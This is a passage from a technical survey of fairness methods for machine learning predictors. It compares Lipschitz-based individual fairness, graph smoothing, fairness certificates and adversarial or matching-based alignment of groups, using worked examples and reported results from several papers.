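A share is hard to train on, because each person counts as either 0 or 1 and a small change in the network usually leaves the share unchanged. Researchers commonly replace each 0 or 1 with the *hinge*, which is 1 plus the excess over the tolerance, or zero if that sum is negative. Kim and colleagues propose a function called SLIDE, which is 0 up to the tolerance, rises to 1 over a short interval of length τ, and then stays at 1.

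| Largest difference | Excess over 0.1 | Count | Hinge | SLIDE with τ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 0.12 | 0.02 | 1 | 1.02 | 0.4 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 1 | 1.40 | 1 |

The hinge penalises the person in the first row almost as much as the person in the second, although only the second exceeds the tolerance. SLIDE follows the count more closely, and Kim and colleagues prove that a predictor trained with it satisfies the original limit in large samples if τ shrinks at a suitable rate. But SLIDE is constant for large violations, so reducing a difference from 0.5 to 0.4 does not lower the penalty.

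Kim and colleagues tested SLIDE on three datasets: Adult (predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year), a bank marketing dataset and a law school dataset. They measured how often the decision stays the same when only the sensitive attribute changes. At similar accuracy, this rate was higher with SLIDE than with the hinge by 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 percentage points, but these differences are within the variation they report.

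They also compared their method with the two older methods on Adult, using published figures for the older two. The table shows balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two true labels) and how often decisions stayed the same when an attribute changed.

| Method | Balanced accuracy | Same decision after changing "spouse" | Same decision after changing gender and race |
|---|---|---|---|
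| SenSR | 78.9% | 93.4% | 98.4% |
| SenSeI | 76.8% | 94.5% | 96.3% |
| Hinge | 76.8% | 93.6% | 96.7% |
| SLIDE | 76.6% | 97.0% | 98.5% |

SLIDE is clearly more consistent than SenSeI at almost the same accuracy. Its advantage over SenSR is less clear, because SenSR is 2.3 points more accurate and about as consistent when gender and race change. None of these figures measures ρ, since a decision can stay the same while the underlying score changes a lot.

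### Smoothing over a graph

Another approach compares real people with each other instead of searching for imaginary ones. It connects similar people in a graph and moves their predictions closer together.

The bent predictor gives David, Emil and Frank, whose school grades are spaced 0.4 apart, predictions of 2.8, 3.0 and 3.6. Suppose we connect David with Emil and Emil with Frank, and move each prediction halfway towards the average of its neighbours' predictions. David's becomes 2.9, Emil's 3.1 and Frank's 3.3, and the steepest slope falls from 1.5 to 0.5. Repeating the step would flatten the predictions further.

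Pérez-Peralta and colleagues apply a more general version of this to the scores of a logistic regression. One of their graphs connects each person with her nearest neighbours, and another with everyone within a fixed distance. A third connects each person with a virtual representative of her group, and the representatives with each other, which pulls the groups' average scores together.

Zhao and Ng built their looser test, described earlier, into training by adding to the loss the average squared difference between each person's prediction and the weighted average of her neighbours' predictions. For comparison, they trained other networks with a penalty on the difference between the two predictions in each connected pair. On the Adult dataset, they tuned both methods so that the share of people whose predictions were more than 0.005 away from their neighbours' average was close to SenSeI's.

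| Method | Balanced accuracy | People more than 0.005 from their neighbours' average |
|---|---|---|
| SenSR | 76.7% | 50.0% |
| SenSeI | 71.0% | 19.4% |
| Penalty on each connected pair | 73.5% | 18.0% |
| Penalty on distance from neighbours' average | 73.7% | 18.1% |

Both graph methods are more accurate than SenSeI at a similar level of consistency, but the two differ from each other by only 0.2 points. The advantage therefore seems to come mainly from using a graph, not from the looser test. Because the test favours methods trained to pass it, Zhao and Ng also measured the differences within connected pairs directly. They found that these differences also fell as the penalty increased, on classification, regression and survival data. Someone with no neighbours automatically passes the test, so they report separately how many people the graph covers.

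### A tolerance that depends on the model

Comparisons between methods can mislead if each method influences the measure of similarity. Many networks first compute a representation of each person and then make predictions from it. If an auditor uses distances in that representation to set the tolerance for differences between predictions, a network that spreads people further apart gets a larger tolerance. Suppose two networks each give the same two patients risk scores that differ by 0.3. If the tolerance is 0.2 for the first network and 0.35 for the second, only the first violates it.

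Ding, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Is Fairness Truly Fair?*, show that this matters in practice for *multi-task learning*, in which one network makes several kinds of prediction. On MIMIC-III, a dataset of hospital records, four training methods each produced their own tolerance, ranging from 0.275 to 0.416. On eICU, another clinical dataset, one of seven methods rose from last place to first when all had to meet the same tolerance. Ding and colleagues recommend choosing one tolerance per dataset and using it for every method.

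The training method ReLiF penalises pairs of inputs whose predictions differ by more than a limit relative to the distance between their representations. The weight of the penalty rises when too many pairs exceed this limit and falls when few do. The table shows the average amount by which differences between predictions exceeded the fixed tolerance.

| Data | ReLiF | Lowest among the other methods reported |
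|---|---|---|
| NYUv2 images | 0.006 | 0.214 |
| MIMIC-III | 0.224 | 0.193 |
| eICU | 0.316 | 0.300 |

ReLiF outperforms the other methods by a wide margin on the images but not on the clinical data. Its Lipschitz penalty still has some effect on MIMIC-III, where removing it raised the excess from 0.224 to 0.241.

These figures are little evidence of fair treatment of patients, however. The audit picks two examples at random and compares the score for one task on the first with the score for a different task on the second. On the clinical data, it might compare one patient's predicted risk of death with another's predicted length of stay. The patients need not be similar, and the audit does not compare demographic groups. The warning about tolerances applies to any method that learns its own representation, since the method can change the scale on which ρ is measured.

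### Proving a limit for similar people

Training can make large differences in predictions for similar people rare, but only a proof can rule them out. A *certificate* is a proven upper limit on how much predictions can differ among people who are similar to a given person. It uses the network's actual weights and the person's own features, so it can be tighter than the product of norms.

Wicker and colleagues enclose everyone within a distance δ of the person in a box, which gives a lowest and a highest value for each feature. They pass these ranges through the network, calculating the lowest and highest value that each layer can produce. The range of final predictions is the certificate. The calculation below uses the three-layer network, a person whose features are both 1, and a distance of 0.1.

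| Stage | First value | Second value |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| After layer 1 | 1.8 to 2.2 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| After layer 2 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| Prediction | 1.26 to 1.54 | |

No two people in the box can get predictions more than 0.28 apart. Two people who are each within 0.1 of the same person are at most 0.2 apart, so with a true constant of 1 their predictions differ by at most 0.2. The product of norms would allow a difference of 0.8. In networks whose layers mix the features more, the ranges can become much too wide, because their calculation ignores that some values can only rise together.

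This takes about as much work as making two ordinary predictions. Earlier methods gave tighter guarantees for all possible inputs, but they were practical only for networks with a few dozen hidden units. Training a network with 32 hidden units could take up to 12 hours on a machine with several graphics processors. Some of that effort goes into implausible cases, such as Wicker and colleagues' example of a three-year-old billionaire who applies for a small business loan.

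They therefore propose *distributional individual fairness*, a guarantee for realistic populations. It limits the average, over a population, of the largest difference between each person's prediction and that of anyone within δ of her. The limit applies to the people in the data and to every population within Wasserstein distance γ of them.

Searching through all such populations is too hard, so Wicker and colleagues enlarge the boxes instead. If a person moves by φ, a box extending δ + φ from her old position still covers her new position and everyone within δ of it, the people similar to her after the move. The computer divides the permitted movement among the boxes to make the average range of predictions as wide as possible. No real shift of the same size can produce a wider average range.

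In the example, suppose δ is 0.1 and people may move by 0.05 on average. The average range grows from 0.28 to 0.42 if all features remain positive. The true average stays at 0.1 because the slope is 1 wherever people move, so the certificate is valid but more than four times the true value. Wicker and colleagues report that their approach can certify networks two orders of magnitude larger than those in earlier work.

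A guarantee for all inputs can supply the constant in Zhao's bound, but a distributional certificate cannot, because it limits only an average, which individuals can exceed. For example, suppose people within 0.1 of each other never get predictions more than 0.05 apart. Six steps of at most 0.1 connect two people who are 0.57 apart, so their predictions differ by at most 6 × 0.05 = 0.3.

### Starting from a fair network

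Certifying a network after training often fails. *Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) cites a 2023 test in which a verification program found violations in 19 of 25 classifiers and could not decide on the other 6. Zhang and Sun therefore verify that the network is fair before training and then try to keep it fair as it learns.

They use a narrow definition of individual fairness, which requires only that changing a person's sensitive attribute never changes the output. This is the Lipschitz condition for people at distance zero, so it does not limit how differently the network may treat two applicants with slightly different test scores. A predictor that does not take the attribute as an input, like Zhao's, satisfies this definition automatically.

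The method starts with a network whose weights are random and close to zero. This network is easy to verify because it gives nearly everyone the same output. For the income data, the verification program divided the possible inputs into 16,000 regions and proved the property for all of them in 38 minutes. For a trained classifier, it spent 178 minutes on 21 of the regions, found violations in 15 and could not decide on the other 6. The untrained network was right in 75.4% of cases, about the same as predicting a low income for everyone.

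During training, the computer randomly replaces some people's sensitive attribute with a different value. The replacement probability is chosen so that, on average, the updates do not favour any value of the attribute. The proof relies on this average and on an approximation for small updates. Individual updates can deviate from the average, and Zhang and Sun bound the probability of large deviations. The theorem therefore does not fully support their later proposition that the trained network is guaranteed to be fair.

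The method was tested on six datasets. The table shows the share of test cases in which changing the attribute left the output unchanged, followed by accuracy.

| Data and attribute | Ordinary training | Wicker and colleagues' method | Zhang and Sun's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law school, gender | 25.6%, 84.4% | 90.4%, 84.0% | 100%, 84.4% |
| Health, gender | 64.1%, 80.7% | 100%, 68.9% | 100%, 80.7% |
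| COMPAS, race | 90.1%, 72.5% | 100%, 55.4% | 100%, 67.8% |
| Income, gender | 96.4%, 83.3% | 99.7%, 83.2% | 100%, 83.2% |

The new method reached 100% for all nine combinations of dataset and attribute that Zhang and Sun tested, with little or no loss of accuracy except on COMPAS, where accuracy fell by almost five percentage points. Training on the income data took 122 seconds, 2% longer than ordinary training, while an older certified method took 497 seconds.

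These results show that the method works well by its own standard, at least on the people in the test data. But the comparison does not include an ordinary network trained without the sensitive attribute, which would also have scored 100%. It is therefore unclear what a university would gain by using this method instead of leaving the attribute out.

### What happens to the groups' errors

A limit on sensitivity can widen the error gap between groups if it stops a predictor from fitting a real relationship. Most experiments so far measure consistency and overall accuracy, so they provide little evidence of how often this happens.

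Pérez-Peralta and colleagues report both sensitivity and differences in error rates. They used the German credit data with age as the sensitive attribute, COMPAS with race, and Adult with gender. The table shows the average change from ordinary logistic regression. All changes are in percentage points except the change in slope. The slope reported is the 99th percentile across pairs.

| Graph | Accuracy | Slope | Difference in error rates |
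|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | −1.7 | −0.006 | −8.0 |
| Everyone within a fixed distance | −1.4 | −0.002 | −7.1 |
| Fixed distance plus group representatives | −0.1 | +0.002 | +2.5 |
| Group representatives only | −2.7 | −0.003 | −2.8 |

The first two graphs noticeably reduced the difference in error rates, although the reported variation is around five points. The slope hardly changed, even with the fixed-distance graph, which Pérez-Peralta and colleagues designed to lower it. A lower constant is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement. They suggest that nearest neighbours often include members of both groups, so smoothing brings the groups' predictions together.

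Their tests of individual settings also suggest that the slope and the difference in error rates can change independently. Repeating the smoothing more often or increasing the fixed distance lowered the slope but left the difference in error rates about the same. Connecting each person with more neighbours also lowered the slope, but the effect on error rates was unpredictable. Stronger smoothing in each step lowered the difference in error rates without changing the slope. Giving more weight to the group representatives raised both.

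However, their measure of error rates can be zero even when the predictor makes very different mistakes in the two groups, because it adds the difference in false positive rates to the difference in false negative rates before taking the absolute value. For example, if one group has a false positive rate of 30% and a false negative rate of 10%, and the other has 10% and 30%, the differences cancel.

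*LipFed* (Selialia, Chandio and colleagues, 2025) addresses group errors more directly. It studies *federated learning*, in which several institutions or devices train a shared model without exchanging their data. The same kind of person may look different in each dataset, for example because cameras vary in quality, so the model may make more errors for that kind of person in one place than in another.

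LipFed compares the average loss of a subgroup at one institution with a weighted average of the losses of related subgroups elsewhere. It might compare Black women in one dataset with white women in another, because both groups are women. If the difference exceeds a tolerance, training adds a penalty equal to the excess times a chosen weight. For example, with losses of 0.5 and 0.3 and a tolerance of 0.05, the excess is 0.15.

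Selialia and colleagues report that, across six datasets, LipFed reduced the variation in subgroups' true positive rates by up to 49%, but made fairness between broader groups somewhat worse. This shows that penalising differences in loss can reduce differences in performance. It is not evidence about ρ because, despite its name, LipFed penalises differences between subgroups' losses and doesn't limit how fast predictions change with a person's features. Training can also shrink the penalty by raising the lower loss, say from 0.3 to 0.45, which would be levelling down. The ordinary training loss discourages this but doesn't rule it out.

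None of these experiments measures ρ, W1(μ0, μ1) and the error gap together, so none tests Zhao's bound. The graph experiment comes closest, but it uses a quantile in place of ρ and does not measure the distance between the groups. A direct test would train several predictors with different proven limits on ρ, using the same data and units. It would compare each predictor's bound with its measured gap, and report both groups' average losses to show whether a smaller gap came from better predictions for one group or worse ones for the other.

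## Bringing the groups closer through learned representations

The bound on the error gap is the product of a factor that depends on ρ and the distance between the groups. Limiting sensitivity lowers only the factor. Zhao proposes to lower the distance too, by training a network to compute new features on which the groups are more alike. An *encoder* g turns a person's features x into a *representation* z = g(x), and the predictor h uses z in place of x, so the prediction is h(g(x)). Here ρ is the Lipschitz constant of h as a function of z.

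### Training against an adversary

By Kantorovich duality, the W1 distance between the groups' representations is the largest difference between the groups' averages that any function of z with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 can produce. Zhao trains a second network f, the *adversary*, to make this difference large, while the encoder and predictor minimise

½ · (e0 + e1) + τ · |average of f(z) in group 0 − average of f(z) in group 1|.

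Here e0 and e1 are the groups' root mean squared errors, and τ sets the weight of the adversary's estimate. The two errors have equal weight even if the groups differ in size. For the six students with z = x, the function f(z) = z gives the full distance of 0.4.

The method needs some limit on the adversary's slope, because otherwise f could make the difference arbitrarily large. Zhao uses *weight clipping*, which resets any weight above a chosen size to that size. This keeps the adversary's Lipschitz constant finite but does not set it to 1, so the estimate of W1 is rough and its scale is unknown. Zhao also clips the predictor's weights.

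Proposition 3.4 in the paper bounds the gap between the groups' predictions after encoding. If the groups' representations are at most ε apart in W1 and h has Lipschitz constant ρ, the groups' predictions are at most ρε apart. If the density of the predictions is also at most C, their cumulative distributions differ by at most 2√(C · ρ · ε) at any point. This is the inequality used earlier for cut-offs, with z in place of x. For ρ = 0.5, C = 1 and ε = 0.02, the cumulative distributions differ by at most 0.2.

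### The Law School experiment

Zhao tested the method on the 1,823 law student records, training on 80% of them to predict undergraduate grade average, with gender as the group. The table shows averages over five runs. The fourth column gives the largest difference between the two groups' cumulative distributions of predictions, which is zero under statistical parity.

| Network | Overall error | Sum of the groups' errors | Difference between prediction distributions | Error gap |
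|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.034 | 0.069 | 0.296 | 0.011 |
| τ = 0.1 | 0.034 | 0.067 | 0.222 | 0.011 |
| τ = 1 | 0.030 | 0.059 | 0.116 | 0.011 |
| τ = 5 | 0.034 | 0.067 | 0.084 | 0.008 |
| τ = 10 | 0.035 | 0.069 | 0.048 | 0.006 |

Compared with the plain network, setting τ = 10 reduced the difference between the prediction distributions by 84% and the error gap by 45%, while the overall error hardly changed. At τ = 1, the prediction distributions were already much closer, but the error gap had not changed.

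The error was lowest at τ = 1. Zhao suspects that clipping the predictor's weights helped by preventing overfitting. The plain network's weights weren't clipped, so τ = 1 is arguably the better baseline. Assuming that the same group did worse in every run, the sum and difference of the two groups' errors give errors of about 0.035 and 0.024 at τ = 1, and about 0.038 and 0.032 at τ = 10. Both errors rose from τ = 1 to τ = 10, and the gap narrowed because the lower one rose more.

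The changes are also hard to attribute to τ alone, because Zhao raised the adversary's clipping value together with τ, from 0.1 to 10. If the adversary has two layers of weights with ReLU between them, multiplying all its weights by 100 multiplies its output by 10,000. Combined with the hundredfold increase in τ, this may have made the penalty on a given difference between the groups grow a million-fold over the table. Zhao reports neither ρ nor the distance between the groups, so the experiment does not test the bound.

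### Why the target has to be aligned too

Proposition 3.4 concerns predictions, not errors, and aligning z alone can widen the error gap. In the employer example from the earlier sections, predicting 3x is correct for everyone. Suppose the employer adds an encoder that computes z = x up to one year of experience and z = 2 − x beyond it. Then z is uniform between 0 and 1 in both groups, so the distance between their representations is zero. But h(z) = 3z makes the same predictions as the folded predictor described earlier, whose average loss is 0 in group 0 and 1.5 in group 1.

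The bound on the error gap depends on the distance between the groups' joint distributions of z and y. An encoder changes only z, so it cannot bring that distance below the W1 distance between the groups' targets, which is 1.5 for the employer.

Chi and colleagues therefore propose two methods that give the adversary the target as well. In *CENet*, the adversary predicts a person's group from z and y, and the encoder learns to make this prediction as poor as possible. In *WassersteinNet*, the adversary estimates the W1 distance between the groups' joint distributions of z and y, and the encoder learns to reduce it. Both methods also minimise the squared error of the predictions.

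Even with the best encoder, CENet's adversary can infer some students' gender from their grades. Among the six students, only Clara earned 3.5 and only David earned 2.7, so either grade is enough to identify the student's gender. Chi and colleagues prove that CENet reaches its optimum when z provides no information about group membership beyond what the target provides. Then z has the same distribution in both groups among people with the same target. The groups' average errors can still differ if some grades are harder to predict than others and the groups have different mixes of grades.

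They state that WassersteinNet has the same property at its optimum, but this is false when the groups' targets differ. Suppose the students' records contain enough other features to tell all six apart, and the encoder returns 1 for the student with the lowest university grade in each group, 2 for the middle one and 3 for the highest. If we pair the students across groups in order of grade, partners have the same z and their grades are 0.4 apart, so the joint distance is 0.4, the lowest possible value. Anna and Frank both earned 3.1, but z is 1 for Anna and 3 for Frank. They overlook in the proof that a coupling must pair some people with different targets, and that z may differ between them.

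To reach this minimum, partners in the best coupling must have the same z, so z must have the same distribution in both groups. A heavy WassersteinNet penalty therefore pushes towards statistical parity, which reduces accuracy. An encoder that recovers every student's university grade exactly, so that z = y, would allow perfect predictions and put CENet's penalty at its optimum. But the distance that Chi and colleagues use for WassersteinNet adds the differences in z and y, which gives 0.8, twice the minimum.

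### Results on five datasets

Chi and colleagues tested both methods with ten random seeds per setting and measured the gap in squared error between groups. They compared the results with those of two older methods. One, by Agarwal and colleagues, keeps each group's error below a chosen level, and the other limits the correlation between predictions and group membership. Two of the datasets have yes-or-no targets, which they treated as numbers.

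| Data | Records | Target | Groups | WassersteinNet | CENet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | Income above $50,000 | Gender | Smaller gap | Gap did not fall reliably, accuracy fell |
| COMPAS | 6,172 | Reoffending | Race | Smaller gap | Smaller gap |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | Violent crime rate | Communities at least 80% white, and others | Smaller gap | Gap did not fall reliably, accuracy fell |
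| Medical insurance | 364 | Medical charges | Gender | Smaller gap | Gap did not fall reliably |
| Law School | 1,823 | Undergraduate grades | Gender | Smaller gap, large loss of accuracy | Smaller gap, large loss of accuracy |

Chi and colleagues report that, on the datasets other than Law School, their methods offered better combinations of accuracy and error gap than the older ones. With an older method that limits each group's error, tightening the limit on the crime data reduced the gap from 0.024 to 0.019, but the share of variation in crime rates that the predictions explained fell from 54% to 39%. The insurance result rests on few men, because the researchers kept only 33 to make the dataset unbalanced, and about ten of those would have been in the test set.

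Chi and colleagues attribute CENet's failures to unstable training. The adversary only approximates the best possible one, and its errors carry over into the encoder's training. CENet's underlying measure of distance makes this worse. If z is 0 for all women and 0.01 for all men, an ideal adversary can tell the groups apart perfectly, even after the encoder halves the difference. W1 would fall by half, which shows the encoder which way to adjust. But the results of both methods generally varied more between runs as the penalty's weight increased.

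The loss of accuracy on Law School seems to contradict Zhao, whose error on the same records hardly rose. Chi and colleagues suspect that the features are noisier for one group than for the other. Another possible explanation is that these grades are hard to predict. The method that limits each group's error explained only 14% of the variation in grades, so predicting the average grade for everybody would give a squared error only about 16% higher. Zhao's error rose by about 17% between τ = 1 and τ = 10. If those errors are squared, which Zhao does not state, the network at τ = 10 may have been no more accurate than predicting the same grade for everybody.

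The prediction distributions also suggest that the network gave nearly everybody the same prediction. A fifth of the records is about 365 students, with some 165 in one group and 200 in the other. Two random samples of these sizes from the same population would typically differ by about 0.09 in their cumulative distributions, unless many predictions were identical. The average difference at τ = 10 was only 0.048, and it varied so much between runs that it must have been close to zero in some of them.

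### Shrinking the representation

An encoder can also reduce the measured distance without making the groups more alike. If it multiplies every z by 0.1, the distance between the groups' representations falls to a tenth, but a predictor ten times as steep still makes the same predictions. The table shows this for the six students and the sloped predictor, starting from z = x.

| Representation | ρ | W1 between the groups' z | ρ · W1 | Zhao's limit on the error gap |
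|---|---|---|---|---|
| z = x | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| z = 0.1x | 5 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 2.05 |
| z = 0.01x | 50 | 0.004 | 0.2 | 20.0 |

The limit in Proposition 3.4 depends on the product of ρ and W1, so it does not change. The limit on the error gap rises because the larger ρ also multiplies the difference between the targets, which the encoder cannot shrink. The penalty in the training objective falls to a hundredth, as if the groups had come closer. The sharper form of the bound, which adds ρ times the difference in z to the difference in y, is 0.6 in all three rows.

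Clipping the predictor's weights guards against this, since a predictor with a limited slope cannot compensate for a very small z. Zhao clips them but does not discuss rescaling. Chi and colleagues mention clipping only for WassersteinNet's adversary. CENet does not have this problem, because if z shrinks tenfold, an adversary that predicts the group can multiply its weights by ten and do as well as before. For any method that penalises W1, a smaller distance is evidence of alignment only if the researchers also report ρ on the same scale.

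### Similar people with different representations

A small Lipschitz constant ρ for h guarantees similar predictions for people with similar representations z, but people with similar records x may have quite different representations. If the encoder g has Lipschitz constant κ, the whole predictor h(g(x)) has a constant of at most ρκ. With ρ = 0.5 and κ = 20, that constant could be as large as 10. If the encoder has a jump, the whole predictor may have no finite constant.

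Training for alignment can reward such an encoder. Suppose department is one of the features, and all the workers in group 0 are in one department and all those in group 1 are in another. The encoder can then compute z = x for the first department and z = x/2 for the second, which makes z uniform between 0 and 1 in both groups. With h(z) = 4.5z, this gives the same predictions as Xu and Strohmer's adjustment, although the encoder does not take the group label as input. Two workers from different departments, each with one year of experience, get predictions of 4.5 and 2.25. Their z values are 0.5 apart, and h satisfies the Lipschitz condition with ρ = 4.5. But if the employer considers department irrelevant, the two workers are at distance zero and should get the same prediction.

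The group guarantees still hold in this example, because they depend only on h and on the distributions of z and y. The individual guarantee also requires a limit on the encoder's sensitivity, under a similarity measure chosen before training. The employer could rule out this encoder by giving the department a weight of zero in that measure, but she would then have to accept groups that are further apart.

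### Aligning predictions instead

Some recent methods bring the groups' predictions closer together without changing the representation. Sohn and colleagues argue that aligning all the features is stricter than fair predictions require. They measure dependence on the group by the highest correlation that any function of the features can have with any function of the group label. A prediction is a function of the features, so it can't depend on the group more than the features do. Removing every difference between the groups' features may therefore destroy useful information that would not have made the predictions unfair. Aligning all the features does have an advantage when several people will train their own predictors on the same data, because it guarantees statistical parity for every predictor.

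Kim, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Through Matching*, pair members of the two groups and penalise the average difference between partners' predictions. Since the pairs form a coupling, this average is an upper limit on the W1 distance between the groups' predictions. The predictor still uses the original features, and shrinking an internal representation cannot lower the penalty. They compared the method with three that align representations, on yes-or-no targets and at similar levels of statistical parity. Their method was more accurate on Adult (83.5% against at most 82.3%) and on Dutch census data (82.0% against at most 81.3%), but on two other datasets it was at most 0.2 points ahead of the best alternative.

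Kim and colleagues also tried including the target when choosing partners, much as Chi and colleagues show the target to the adversary. When the groups' acceptance rates on Adult were 3.3 percentage points apart, this raised accuracy from 80.6% to 81.0% and reduced the gap in true positive rates from 5.2 to 4.3 points. But it also made the partners' features less similar, and Kim and colleagues generally recommend pairing on features alone. They show that if the predictor is Lipschitz, partners with similar features also help keep the groups' predictions close within subsets of the population, such as married people.

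For numerical targets, Wang and colleagues let the user choose how far apart the groups' predictions may be. They start from an ordinary predictor and adjust the difference between the groups at each percentile, keeping the weighted average of the two groups' predictions unchanged. The best adjustment for squared loss depends on which distance the user limits. Limiting W1 shrinks every difference by the same amount, stopping at zero, while limiting W2 multiplies every difference by the same factor. Limiting W∞, the largest difference at any percentile, removes only the part of each difference that exceeds the limit.

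The table applies the three rules to the employer's perfect predictions, which run from 0 to 3 in group 0 and from 0 to 6 in group 1. In each case the limit is half the original distance.

| Percentile | Original difference | After limiting W1 | After limiting W2 | After limiting W∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.30 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 50th | 1.50 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 90th | 2.70 | 1.82 | 1.35 | 1.50 |

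Partial parity can add much less error than full parity. Under the W2 rule, halving every difference moves each prediction half as far as full parity would, so the added squared error is a quarter as large. Wang and colleagues found roughly this ratio in simulations. They also predicted the logarithm of income for 207,019 California adults, comparing white and non-white people. Full parity reduced the distance between the groups' predictions by more than 90% and lowered the explained share of variation by 0.8 percentage points, from 58.2%. Allowing half the original distance to remain recovered about 61% of that loss. With white, Black and Asian adults as three groups, the largest remaining distance was always between Black and Asian adults, so comparing each group only with the white majority would have missed it.

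These results cover predictions and overall accuracy, but not whether the groups' errors moved closer together. Like Xu and Strohmer's adjustment, this one uses each person's group label, so it can give different predictions to two people with identical features.
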